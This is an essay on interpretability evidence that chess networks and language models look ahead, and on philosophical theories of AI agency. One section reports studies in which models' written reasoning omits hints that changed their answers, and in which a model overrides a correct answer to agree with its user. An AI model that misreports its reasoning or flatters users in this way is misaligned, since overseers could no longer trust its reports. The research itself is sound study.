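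Psychologists can learn about a process from how long it takes. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles. People took about a second longer for every 60 degrees between the two, which suggests that they were rotating the object in their minds. A chess network that outputs its move in one pass runs the same fixed series of calculations for every position, so timing doesn't help and researchers have to examine the calculations themselves. This work is called *mechanistic interpretability*, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines partly by its aim of finding the causal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour.

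Finding a mechanism doesn't settle what to call it. Konigsberg points out that psychologists agreed that people have inner processes of the relevant kind, whereas AI researchers also have to decide which processes count as "reasoning". Grzankowski admits he has no complete account of what intelligence requires, and without one, a sceptic can dismiss any mechanism that is found. *The Mimicry Trap*, by Gilestro, describes how people have often conceded that an unfamiliar kind of mind performs well, then denied that the performance is evidence of intelligence by calling it imitation or surface patterning. They could dismiss a mechanism in the same way.

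Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanisms carry out a given task within a single model, instead of asking about language models as a class. For a chess network, we can ask whether it weighs its options. A reasonable standard would be that it represents the consequences of more than one possible move, and that these representations affect which move it plays.

### Reading a network and changing it

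Most of the relevant experiments use the network of Leela Chess Zero, the engine whose network plays well even without its usual search. The most studied version has 15 layers, or successive rounds of calculation, and about 109 million adjustable numbers. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, and every layer revises all the lists, which make up the network's inner activity. Each layer contains 24 attention heads, components that pass information from one square's list to another's. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which determine how much information each square takes from every square, including itself.

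A probe is a small program that researchers train to read one piece of information from the network's activity. They record that activity for thousands of positions and label each position with the fact they are looking for, such as whether White has both bishops. They adjust the probe until it predicts the labels, then test it on new positions. If it still succeeds, the activity contains the information in a form that a simple program can extract.

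A network may not use the information that a probe can read from it. Suppose a tiny network holds two numbers, *a* and *b*, and its output is 3*a*. A probe could read *b* perfectly, but changing *b* from 1 to 100 would not change the output. A probe may also succeed because it has learned to compute much of the information itself. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network, whose weights are random.

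To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change its activity and see what happens to the output. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues give an example in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using a short puzzle. White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The researchers make a second version of the position with a small change on h6 that affects which move is best. They run the network on both versions, then run it on the original again, replacing its activity for one square at one layer with the activity from the altered version. If the network now gives the knight sacrifice a much lower probability, the replaced activity must have carried information the network needed to choose that move.

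In early layers, replacing the activity for h6 has the largest effect, because the two versions differ only on that square. In late layers, the important square is g6, where the knight will land, because the network calculates a move's final score from the squares where it starts and ends. In the middle layers, the effect is strong at h4, which the rook will reach only after Black has replied.

Researchers measure such effects in log-odds. If the correct move's probability falls from *p* to *q*, the reduction is

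$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A fall from 50% to 13%, for instance, is a reduction of about 1.9 in log odds. An intervention can also do general damage, as pulling out a random wire might stop a radio, so its effect means little until researchers compare it with that of similar changes elsewhere in the network.

### Looking ahead in a single pass

The first studies of this kind looked for information about the current position. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes how Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to trace when and where AlphaZero acquired human chess concepts. The concept of having both bishops, for example, was clearest very late in training and in the middle to late layers. In 2024 Adam Karvonen found that a model trained only on written lists of moves had formed a representation of the board and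 used it in its calculations. Neither result shows that a network represents positions that haven't arisen yet.

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues built a chess player that reaches grandmaster level without explicit search, which made it more pressing to find out what happens inside such systems. Their largest network had 270 million adjustable numbers and learned from 10 million games. "No explicit search" describes only the program around the network, so the network might still have learned to look ahead as part of its own calculation.

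Jenner and colleagues looked for this in Leela in the same year. They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept only those that Leela solved and a weaker network could not. This left about 22,500 positions in which a good move was hard to find without looking ahead. In each, they studied the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up move.

They had three lines of evidence. The activity for the square where the follow-up move would land was unusually important to the network's choice. Certain attention heads carried information between that square and other squares. And a probe could identify the follow-up move from the network's activity while it was still choosing the first one. The interventions gave these results:

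| What the researchers changed | What happened to the correct first move | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The activity for the follow-up move's landing square, at layer 10 | Its log-odds fell by 1.88 on average (for example, from 50% to 13%) | 0.55 on average for the most sensitive of 61 other squares (from 50% to 37%) |
| One weight in one attention head, which passes information from that square back to the first move's landing square | Its log-odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles (from 50% to less than 18%) | Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect |
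| What the heads for the relevant type of piece take from that square | Its log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles | Little effect for other types of piece or a random square |

The heads in the last row each follow the moves of one type of piece. The researchers found 22 heads that focus on squares a knight's move away, 27 that do the same for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. In the knight puzzle, the rook heads would allow the network to register what a rook on h4 could attack, although no rook is there yet. A different head then passes information from h4 back to g6, where the network needs it to score the sacrifice.

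The probe identified the follow-up move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. This result alone would show only that the information was present, but together with the interventions it is strong evidence that Leela uses look-ahead in positions of this kind. Jenner and colleagues did not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position or compares different lines of play, and they could not fully explain its method.

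Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles in which the network gave two lines of play about an even chance each. When he disrupted the activity for the square where one line's follow-up move would land, the network often became more likely to begin the other line. So the network's representation of later moves in one line can affect whether it chooses another. The effects were smaller than in the earlier study, as one would expect when the network already gives both moves similar odds.

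Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh in a sequence that counts both players' moves. The signal weakened with distance, and the probe's accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on an untrained network. Probes could also read the opponent's replies, but in his interventions Cruz found no significant direct effect from them. The network may still use that information, because changing one square at a time can miss a calculation spread across many squares.

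### Look-ahead or stored patterns?

A critic of Jenner and colleagues' study argued that all their results were compatible with pattern recognition. Leela has seen a vast number of positions, so it may have learned patterns that extend over several moves, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a file for a rook. To recognise that pattern, Leela would have to check that the rook could reach h4, so disrupting Leela's activity for h4 would disrupt the recognition. The critic held that an algorithm would also work in unusual positions, whereas patterns have to be learned from many examples.

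The critic tested this on 1,895 composed chess problems that had a single winning move. Leela produces both a move and an estimate of its chances of winning. If it had chosen the right move by calculating ahead to checkmate, its estimate should have been high. But in the mating problems the estimate was around 40% when it found the right first move and around 30% when it didn't. Longer mates were no harder for it than shorter ones. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation accounts for little of Leela's skill at puzzles, but accepted that it might sometimes contribute.

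One of the study's authors replied that the composed problems were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move only because it happened to look natural. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that a weaker network could solve. The author also conceded that look-ahead might well account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and that most of the network's adjustable numbers probably store knowledge and patterns. The author placed Leela far from both ends of a scale that runs from a lookup table to a brute-force search with no chess knowledge.

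The critic expected a sharper boundary. Some small networks memorise answers at first, then learn a general procedure after long training, a change researchers call grokking. The critic thought nothing like this had happened in Leela, and the author agreed that Leela probably had not reached any such turning point.

Cruz's results are mixed evidence on this question. The same attention head does a similar job at different points in a sequence, which suggests that the network has learned something more general than a list of particular combinations. But the head matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and it matters more in positions that lead to checkmate. This seems more like a set of flexible patterns than an all-purpose search. Cruz says he can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

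The contrast between pattern matching and thinking may also be too sharp. Lupyan, in *DIC/ISC/CRIA Seminar in Cognitive Informatics*, argues that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it. He points out that language models can turn "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair", although the main words are nonsense. Human chess masters also rely heavily on familiar patterns. So even if the critic is right about Leela, that wouldn't show that it cannot think. It would count against saying that Leela searches, if searching means explicitly working through different lines, and nobody has shown that Leela does this.

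### Finding the right move and playing another

Later work found that a network can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move Leela would play if it stopped after each layer. When stopped after layer 10, Leela had a rating of 1082, compared with 2268 for the complete network. But in many puzzles, Leela would have played the winning move if stopped at an earlier layer, and the complete network chose a different one. The researchers called these "forgotten puzzles", and nearly half of those in their main collection led to checkmate.

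Repeating Jenner and colleagues' experiments on 8,648 forgotten puzzles revealed much the same signs of look-ahead. The follow-up move's landing square still mattered, and probes identified that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. In one mate-in-two puzzle, removing a single attention weight reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network was still using the right continuation even though it preferred a different move.

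The final layers seemed to bias the network towards caution. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. To test whether caution was the cause, the researchers adjusted activity near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved, so caution sometimes helped.

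The network learns to imitate the results of Leela's search and never trains on puzzles as such, but nearly all of these were mistakes by that standard too. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them, so the training would have rewarded the solution if these positions had come up. They suggest that the network had learned a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games and misapplied it to these puzzles. When they restored Leela's normal search and gave it enough time, the engine recovered the forgotten solutions.

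In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how a newer Leela network chooses between rival moves. They broke its activity down into features, simpler components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as an opposing knight, and removed them one at a time to see how each affected a move's probability. In one position, White's queen could give checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The calculation behind the checkmate included both the white bishop that made it possible and a black rook's defence. Lin and colleagues attribute the network's failure to favour checkmate to excessive weight on defensive considerations around one of White's pawns.

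They also report that the calculations for different candidate moves run largely in parallel. Stockfish examines one line after another and can print the results, but Leela's network produces no such list, so the researchers had to reconstruct each calculation from its effects. Their labels for the features are also approximate. They describe one feature as responding to checkmate threats by the opposing queen, but it fitted their rule for such threats in only 67% of the cases they checked.

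### Planning a rhyme

Language models don't have a square for each future word, so researchers have to look for plans in them in other ways. Earlier studies used probes to predict a model's later words from its current activity, but Jenner and colleagues note that those studies did not focus on whether this information affected the next word. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit".

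Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green", and the earlier words changed to lead up to it. So the model had more than one possible ending available, and the active one influenced the earlier words. This evidence meets much the same standard as the chess experiments, at least for this task.

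The same study followed the model as it added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the total while another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from text written by people, and learned to do the addition separately.

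On Queloz and Beckmann's view, the model's mistake about its method doesn't show that it can't add. But the mistake means that a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached an answer. Tracing has limits too, since it relies on a simplified copy of the model. Lindsey and colleagues said that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

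Language models can also drop correct answers, as Leela does. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which researchers could read the right answer from a model's middle layers, but later layers overrode it when the prompt included false examples or because the model tended to agree with its user.

### Can written reasoning be trusted?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Konigsberg argues that this tracing is still needed, because the written reasoning is itself an output and needs explaining as much as the answer does. In one experiment he describes, researchers hinted in the prompt that a particular answer was correct. The hints changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In another, researchers cut the reasoning short or put errors into it, and the final answer often stayed the same, which suggests that in those cases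 it didn't depend on the written steps.

He also argues that if the written steps reflected a model's real reasoning, different attempts at the same question would not disagree, but this doesn't follow, because models usually generate text with some randomness. Two attempts can involve different reasoning, and each text could still accurately record the reasoning behind it. A person who tries a hard problem twice may also reason differently the second time.

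Most of these experiments used models built before developers began training models specifically to reason at length. For the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions for two newer models and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Konigsberg quotes OpenAI conceding in 2025 that its models' written reasoning isn't a complete or fully transparent account of their internal computations.

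A model's written account of its reasoning can be incomplete and still help it reach an answer. A model can use a hint without writing anything about it, but if a calculation is too long to complete in a single pass, the model has to store intermediate results somewhere, and the text is the obvious place. For example, in ARC Prize's standard set-up for the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra lost any information about a game that it hadn't written in its notes, unless it worked it out again. The notes may have left out some of the reasons for its moves, but the model had to rely on them to remember the game.

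So whether the text affects the answer is a separate question from whether it mentions everything else that affected the answer. Researchers can test the first by editing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. To test the second, they need to know what the other influences were, either because they planted them, as with the hints, or because they have traced the model's inner activity.

### From weighing options to understanding

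Leela's network meets the standard for weighing options in at least some positions. It represents later moves in more than one line of play, and disrupting its representation of one line can shift its choice towards another, though it compares them within a single pass and does not work through an explicit list. The evidence comes mostly from tactical puzzles that researchers selected because they seemed to require look-ahead. In quieter positions, the network may rely on much simpler cues.

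The same may not be true of every strong chess network. Ruoss and colleagues trained one with a design similar to Leela's, and Jenner and colleagues think it might also have learned to look ahead. But it scores one candidate move at a time, so any comparison between moves happens outside the network. It might still represent what would follow from the move it is scoring, and researchers could test this with the same kinds of intervention.

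How strongly these results support the view that Leela understands chess positions depends on what understanding requires. On a model-based account, there is a good case that Leela understands some tactical positions, because its inner activity captures how the pieces could move and what would follow. The forgotten puzzles complicate that case, because Queloz and Beckmann hold that understanding requires a sound mechanism that controls the output, and in these puzzles the sound mechanism doesn't control it. One could say that Leela understands these positions but fails to act on that understanding, or that it has only part of what understanding requires. On an ability-based account, Leela's failure on these puzzles counts against its understanding them, though the full engine understands them better when it has enough time to search.

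None of this would persuade Searle, who argued that the symbols inside a chess program could just as well stand for baseball plays. Nothing in a list of 768 numbers labels it as being about a rook. But the interpretation isn't arbitrary. The rook heads connect squares that a rook could move between, and researchers can predict which move will become less likely when they disrupt the activity for h4. It would be very hard to find a set of baseball plays that fitted all of this equally well. Searle could answer that a good fit only gives researchers a way to describe the numbers, and that the network is no more aware of a rook than the man in his room is of a hamburger. The experiments can't answer that objection, because they track what information the network uses, and nobody knows which patterns of activity, if any, would amount to awareness.

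## When is a system that chooses an agent?

In some positions, the network of Leela Chess Zero compares lines of play before it moves. Whether that makes it an agent, something that acts in pursuit of goals, depends on what agency requires. Philosophers define agency so differently that one definition includes earthquakes and another excludes all language models.

Three systems make good test cases. The first is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when it gets warmer. The second is a chess engine such as Stockfish. The third is a language-model agent, which is a language model with tools and a memory. Suppose someone has asked it to fix a bug in a large program. It reads the code, runs tests, keeps notes on what it has tried, and tries something else when a fix fails.

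### Predicting a system by its goals

Dennett's account starts from how people predict things. They can predict a falling stone from the laws of physics, and an alarm clock from its design. Neither method works well for a chess engine in the middle of a game. At its fastest, Stockfish searches so many positions in one second that a person checking one per second would need about 16 years to follow them. People can predict its moves much more quickly by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then asking what a sensible player would do. If its opponent leaves a queen undefended, the engine will probably take the queen. Dennett called this method the intentional stance. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes his definition of an intentional system as anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way.

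A thermostat only just passes. We can predict that it will turn on the heating by saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it to be 20 degrees. But someone who knows about the switch can predict this without mentioning beliefs, and the thermostat does very little else. The language-model agent passes much more easily. Whatever program it is working on, we can expect it to read the error message and change something if its tests still fail after a repair, which nobody could predict from the numbers in its network.

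List expects many people to object that this makes agency depend on the observer. A Martian who could calculate the path of every electron in the computer would have no use for the intentional stance, but it would be strange if the engine stopped being an agent whenever she looked at it. Dennett replied that she would be missing something real. Many different electronic states would lead the engine to take the queen, and only someone who thinks in terms of goals can see what they have in common. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* follows this part of Dennett's view and treats the simplest kind of goal-directedness as an objective pattern in behaviour, which the stance lets people recognise.

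List prefers to treat successful prediction as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. Take Block's lookup machine, which replies as Aunt Bertha would. Anyone could predict the gist of its replies from what she believes and wants, so by Dennett's definition it seems to be an intentional system. List could answer that these successful predictions are misleading evidence, because the machine has no beliefs or desires that produce its replies.

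### What caused the movement?

On the causal theory of action, which the philosopher Donald Davidson defended from 1963 onwards, a movement is an action if the agent's own beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, contrast a person who reaches for a bicycle with one whom the wind pushes towards it. The two may end up in the same place, but only the first has acted. The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, realises that he could let go, and is so unnerved by the thought that he loses his grip. His belief and desire caused the man's fall, but he didn't drop him on purpose.

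List offers a test for the right kind of cause. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would have acted with it in other similar circumstances. When someone raises her arm to vote yes, her intention meets both conditions. Without it her arm would have stayed down, and with it her arm would still have gone up if she had been sitting in a different chair. The rhyming experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku was a similar test. When researchers changed the word the model had planned to end on, it wrote a different line, so the plan made a difference to the words, much as an intention would.

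But a thermostat passes this test too. If its sensor had not registered cold, the heating would have stayed off, and whenever it does register cold, the heating comes on. So the test can show that a state controls behaviour without showing that the state is a belief or a desire.

Dung, following Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, holds that a belief has some internal structure, changes in response to evidence, and can combine with other information and with different desires. The thermostat's reading can only switch the heating. Stockfish comes closer to meeting these conditions because its information about the board can serve more than one goal. If a programmer reversed the sign of its evaluation function, the same search would look for ways to lose. But it can't combine that information with anything outside chess. The language-model agent seems far more flexible. If it learns that a database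 is offline, it may postpone a test, warn the user or look for a backup, depending on its task.

People disagree about whether there are beliefs behind that flexibility. At a May 2026 symposium on AI agency organised by the research consortium IVADO, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi said that language models are sophisticated statistical systems that reproduce patterns in text and have no beliefs, desires or intentions (Facal 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*). List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a model might well form beliefs, because representing the world accurately would help it predict text. They think whether models have done so is largely an empirical question. Hattiangadi is right that a system can behave like an agent without having an agent's capacities. But calling a model a statistical system doesn't rule out beliefs, any more than calling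 a person a biochemical system does.

For intentional action in the full sense, Dung also requires that the reasons be the system's own. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain works out how to move her hand, but she is unaware of those calculations and they are not her reasons for reaching. Dung suggests that a system with beliefs owns its reasons if it can reflect on them and endorse or reject them, and he leaves open whether there are other ways. The language-model agent can write a criticism of its own plan, but the experiments with planted hints showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer, so a written criticism is weak evidence that the model is examining the reasons it acted on.

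### Are the rejected moves alternatives?

List sets three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, it must have alternative possibilities, and its beliefs, goals or intentions must control what it does. He thinks the second condition also matters for agency, because when we explain someone's behaviour by her goals, we assume that she had options. For example, political scientists who explain why people voted for one party assume that those people could have voted for another.

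A deterministic chess engine always chooses the same move when the position, settings and amount of search are the same. If it scores 35 moves and plays one, the other 34 appear to be alternatives, but the engine may never have been able to play them.

List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Let *s* be the complete state of the computer and *m(s)* the move that follows from it. A coarser description, such as "White wants to win and has ten seconds left", fits many complete states. If *S* is the set of those states, the moves that the coarse description leaves open are

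$$\{\,m(s) : s\in S\,\}.$$

Suppose other tasks sometimes slow the computer down, so the engine stops its search a little earlier and plays a bishop move instead of a knight move. Each complete state of the computer leads to exactly one move, but the coarse description leaves both open. For List, the alternatives that matter are those at the level where we talk about goals and choices, and they can include options the agent would never take. Martin Luther supposedly said he could do nothing but stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values.

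This kind of openness doesn't show that a system chooses, since "someone tossed a coin" also leaves heads and tails open, and a coin makes no choice. The moves an engine rejects are alternatives in List's sense only if we have good reason to describe the engine as an agent making a choice. List considers a chess computer that scores every legal move and plays the best, and concludes that we have no such reason, because we could describe it equally well, without mentioning choice, as a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next. He says much the same of a thermostat. He would credit a system with choice only if treating it as an agent explained it clearly better than not doing so, as may be true of very complex AI systems.

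The thermostat's rule can be stated in one sentence. A chess engine's rule, stated without the evaluation function, would be something like Shannon's impossibly large dictionary of moves. List admits in a footnote that the rule stated with the function may still describe a choice between better and worse moves. A programmer could answer that finding the largest of 35 numbers is only arithmetic. List's verdict is therefore more secure for the thermostat than for the chess engine.

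In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) applied very similar conditions to systems that combine a language model with memory and planning. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, his two examples were Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. He concluded that both have what he calls functional free will. Because Martela decides what the fictional drone can do, the drone can only illustrate what the conditions imply. Voyager is better evidence, since it sets itself tasks and revises its tactics. But its builders gave it the aim of discovering as many different things as possible, so it chooses only the steps towards that aim. List finds Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own, though he doesn't claim that any current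 system has free will. He would also drop the word "functional", because it makes this sound like a lesser kind of free will.

### More and less of an agent

Dung doesn't think that every system has to be either an agent or not, with nothing in between. He describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and acting for reasons. The first is the basis for the others. A robot that moved entirely at random might need no help from anyone, but without some goal it would not be an agent. Nor is a pocket calculator, because there is no state that it keeps trying to reach or maintain. All living things are goal-directed in this minimal sense, and so are chess engines. (Other researchers have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness.)

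Goals can guide behaviour in two ways. In what psychologists call goal-directed control, a system works out the value of an action *a* from its possible outcomes *o*:

$$EV(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,V(o),$$

where *P* is the probability of the outcome given the action and *V* is how much the system values it. In habitual control, the system has learned a value for the action itself and doesn't consider the outcome. Suppose that a rat gets food nine times in ten when it presses a lever, and that the food is worth 10 to it. Both kinds of control then give pressing a value of 9. Now an experimenter makes the food nauseating, away from the lever, so that it is worth nothing. A rat with goal-directed control stops pressing. A rat that presses out of habit carries on at first, because its stored 9 hasn't changed.

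A similar test would distinguish between chess programs that play equally well. A program that used Shannon's evaluation function would play differently as soon as someone changed the queen's value from 9 to 0. The grandmaster-level network that learned Stockfish's scores for individual moves would keep protecting its queen until someone retrained it, so by Dung's standard it seems to play mostly out of habit.

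He counts planning towards agency only if the system has learned which steps lead to its goals, because he thinks hard-wired behaviour is not flexible enough. This has the stranger result that Deep Blue would get little or no credit for looking twelve turns ahead, because its programmers wrote its search and its scoring. AlphaZero would get some, because it learned for itself which positions lead to a win.

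Dung says that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one, so two systems often can't be ranked. Stockfish pursues its goal in a more sophisticated way than a thermostat. But the thermostat scores higher on autonomy and efficacy, because it can run all winter without help and heats a room, while Stockfish waits for someone to start a game and affects only the board. So neither has more agency. A language model on its own also scores low on autonomy and efficacy, because it waits for a prompt and produces only text. With tools and a long task, it scores higher on both. List thinks that waiting for a prompt matters little, and compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant.

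Chai and Railton use seven dimensions instead of five, but they also think agency can begin in very simple systems. Their example is a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef. They see much less agency in a motion-sensitive light switch, which only starts a fixed response. A thermostat seems closer to the switch than to the larva.

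Much of the argument about AI systems concerns where their goals come from. At the symposium, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre said that an agent has to pursue its own ends, and that people still set AI systems' goals. Chai and Railton don't require an agent to pursue its own ends, but they point out that people and animals can revise their final goals as well as their plans, which makes them more adaptable. The philosopher Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, whose biology and upbringing also shape what they want. His warning is fair, but people can sometimes question what their upbringing gave them. Sebo reserves "rational agency" for systems that can assess and revise their own beliefs and desires in this way.

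### Having something to lose

Barandiaran and Almendros set three conditions for agency, and their model case, a bacterium that swims towards sugar, meets all three. The first is individuality, which the bacterium has because it makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The second is normativity. Because the bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself or die, sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whatever anyone else thinks. The third is interactional asymmetry, which means that the bacterium adjusts its own swimming to get more sugar rather than drifting there. A hospital patient who benefits from a nurse's care doesn't meet this third condition in that interaction, because the nurse is the one acting.

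People pursue many goals that have nothing to do with staying alive. Barandiaran and Almendros explain these goals by a second kind of self-maintenance, in which a person's actions sustain the habits that make her who she is. Someone who identifies as a philosopher struggles over a paragraph partly because writing well is part of that identity. This could also explain how a hunger striker can act against her body's needs.

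Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails the first two conditions and largely fails the third. It isn't clear whether the individual would be the text passing through the model, the fixed numbers that transform it, or the hardware, and none of these makes or maintains itself. Nothing is good or bad for the model, since engineers chose the error that its training reduced. The model also acts only in response to prompts. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They accept that memory and tools make the system more truly the source of what it does, but they still deny that it is an agent.

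Some of their supporting evidence is out of date. They wrote that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but in the ARC-AGI-3 games GPT-6 Astra wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. They also warned that errors build up when no person is watching. If each of 50 steps has a 98% chance of success, and any mistake ruins the result, the task succeeds about 36% of the time. An agent that tests its own work can do much better. But a system could correct every mistake it made and still have nothing to lose, so these improvements don't satisfy their main requirement.

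That requirement addresses why an outcome should matter to the system itself, which the other accounts leave out. It is less convincing as a condition on every kind of agency. A woman who became immortal and no longer needed food would still make plans and carry them out, so it would be odd to say that she had stopped acting. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that she still has habits and an identity to maintain. But then agency doesn't depend on being at risk of death, and a machine whose activity continually reshaped and sustained its own habits might qualify. The language-model agent rewrites its notes, but its work usually leaves the model itself unchanged.

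### Agency without intelligence, or the reverse?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that systems such as ChatGPT can act successfully without needing to understand, and he calls them agency without intelligence. At the 2026 symposium, Barandiaran suggested that contemporary AI is better described as intelligence without agency. They are discussing much the same systems and agree that these perform impressively, but Floridi ties intelligence to understanding and reflection, while Barandiaran seems willing to use the word for impressive performance. They also set very different standards for agency.

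In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier raises two objections to Floridi's claim. The first is that a language model produces a meaningful text only together with a person, who writes a suitable prompt, checks the answer and asks for corrections. If the real agent is the pair, it isn't free of intelligence, because one of the two is human. This accurately described how people used ChatGPT in 2023, when she was writing. It applies less well to an agent that repairs software and tests its own work, because the person who set the task may contribute little more than a manager who assigns a job and looks at the result.

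Van Lier's second objection is that Floridi's idea of an agent is too broad. In 2004 he and J. W. Sanders described an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment, and they accepted that in this respect a man is no different from an earthquake. Van Lier replies that we already have the word "cause" for that. Her objection works against this definition, but List quotes another passage from the same paper, which describes the artificial agents under discussion as "interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive", a description that no earthquake fits.

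Van Lier would call something an agent only if some things are up to it. She cites the philosopher Helen Steward's point that an animal has to eat but can settle when it eats, how fast, and how it gets to the food. She also takes from Edmund Husserl the idea that an agent follows stable patterns but can always depart from them, just as we can roughly predict a friend's behavior from her habits, though she may act differently. A language model's output is also partly predictable and partly random, and van Lier leaves open whether that is enough for agency. She asks, for instance, whether a model can choose not to answer, and whether the patterns in its text are its own or ours.

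Randomness doesn't seem to make a system an agent, since a thermostat that occasionally ignored the temperature would only work less well. List, who dislikes alcohol, makes the related point that his friends can predict he will order something else in a restaurant, but the choice is still his.

### Three systems compared

List himself judged the thermostat and the chess computer, Dung judged the chess engine, and Barandiaran and Almendros judged the language model. Most of the other entries come from applying an account's conditions to a case the account's author did not discuss in detail.

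| Account | Thermostat | Chess engine | Language-model agent with tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Barely, since there is so little to predict | Yes, within chess | Yes, across many tasks |
| Causal theory | No, its reading can serve only one purpose | Doubtful, its information serves different goals but only in chess | Depends on whether it has beliefs and desires |
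| List | No | No, though his footnote raises a doubt | Yes, if treating it as an agent explains it clearly better |
| Dung | At most minimally goal-directed, but works alone in the physical world | Goal-directed, with little autonomy or efficacy | Higher on several dimensions, but reflection on its own reasons is uncertain |
| Barandiaran and Almendros | No | No | No, though tools bring it closer on one condition |
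| Floridi and Sanders's broad definition | Yes | Yes | Yes |

We can find out which of these disagreements are about facts by imagining that everyone had a complete record of what happens inside each system and how it would behave in any situation. Hattiangadi and her opponents would then have much less to argue about. The record would show whether a language model has stable representations that guide its answers, although they might still disagree about how stable these must be to count as beliefs. It would also show how often an agent catches its own mistakes and how much help it needs.

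Barandiaran and List would still disagree, because their dispute is over whether an agent has to build and maintain itself. Neither disputes that language models fail to do so. Whether an earthquake is an agent also depends on what agency requires, since what earthquakes do is already known. At the symposium, Facal noticed that disagreements about AI often turned out to be about agency itself.

A disagreement about a concept can still matter, because people want the concept for different purposes. Dominic Martin, a professor of ethics, suggested at the symposium that discussions should start from the practical question at stake. A bank deciding whether to let an AI system move money needs to know how well the system plans, how much it can do without approval and what it tends to aim for. Dung's dimensions suit that purpose well. The bank has little reason to care whether the system maintains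 itself, but someone asking whether anything could be good or bad for the system may care a great deal.

### Acting without understanding

The formula for expected value helps explain why agency and understanding don't always go together. Its first part, *P*, describes what leads to what, and a system that gets this right over a wide range of cases meets at least some of the requirements of model-based accounts of understanding. The second part, *V*, describes the system's goals. A weather model or AlphaFold may get the first part right and have nothing that corresponds to the second. People with locked-in syndrome can move only their eyes but still understand, and Dung counts them as agents with almost no efficacy, or power to act.

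A system can also be an agent without much understanding, because habit can take the place of prediction. The sponge larva swims towards light without knowing what light is or why a reef is a good place to settle. The rat that keeps pressing the lever has a stored value for pressing and doesn't need to know what the lever does. Such a system can pursue its goals successfully for a long time in a stable environment.

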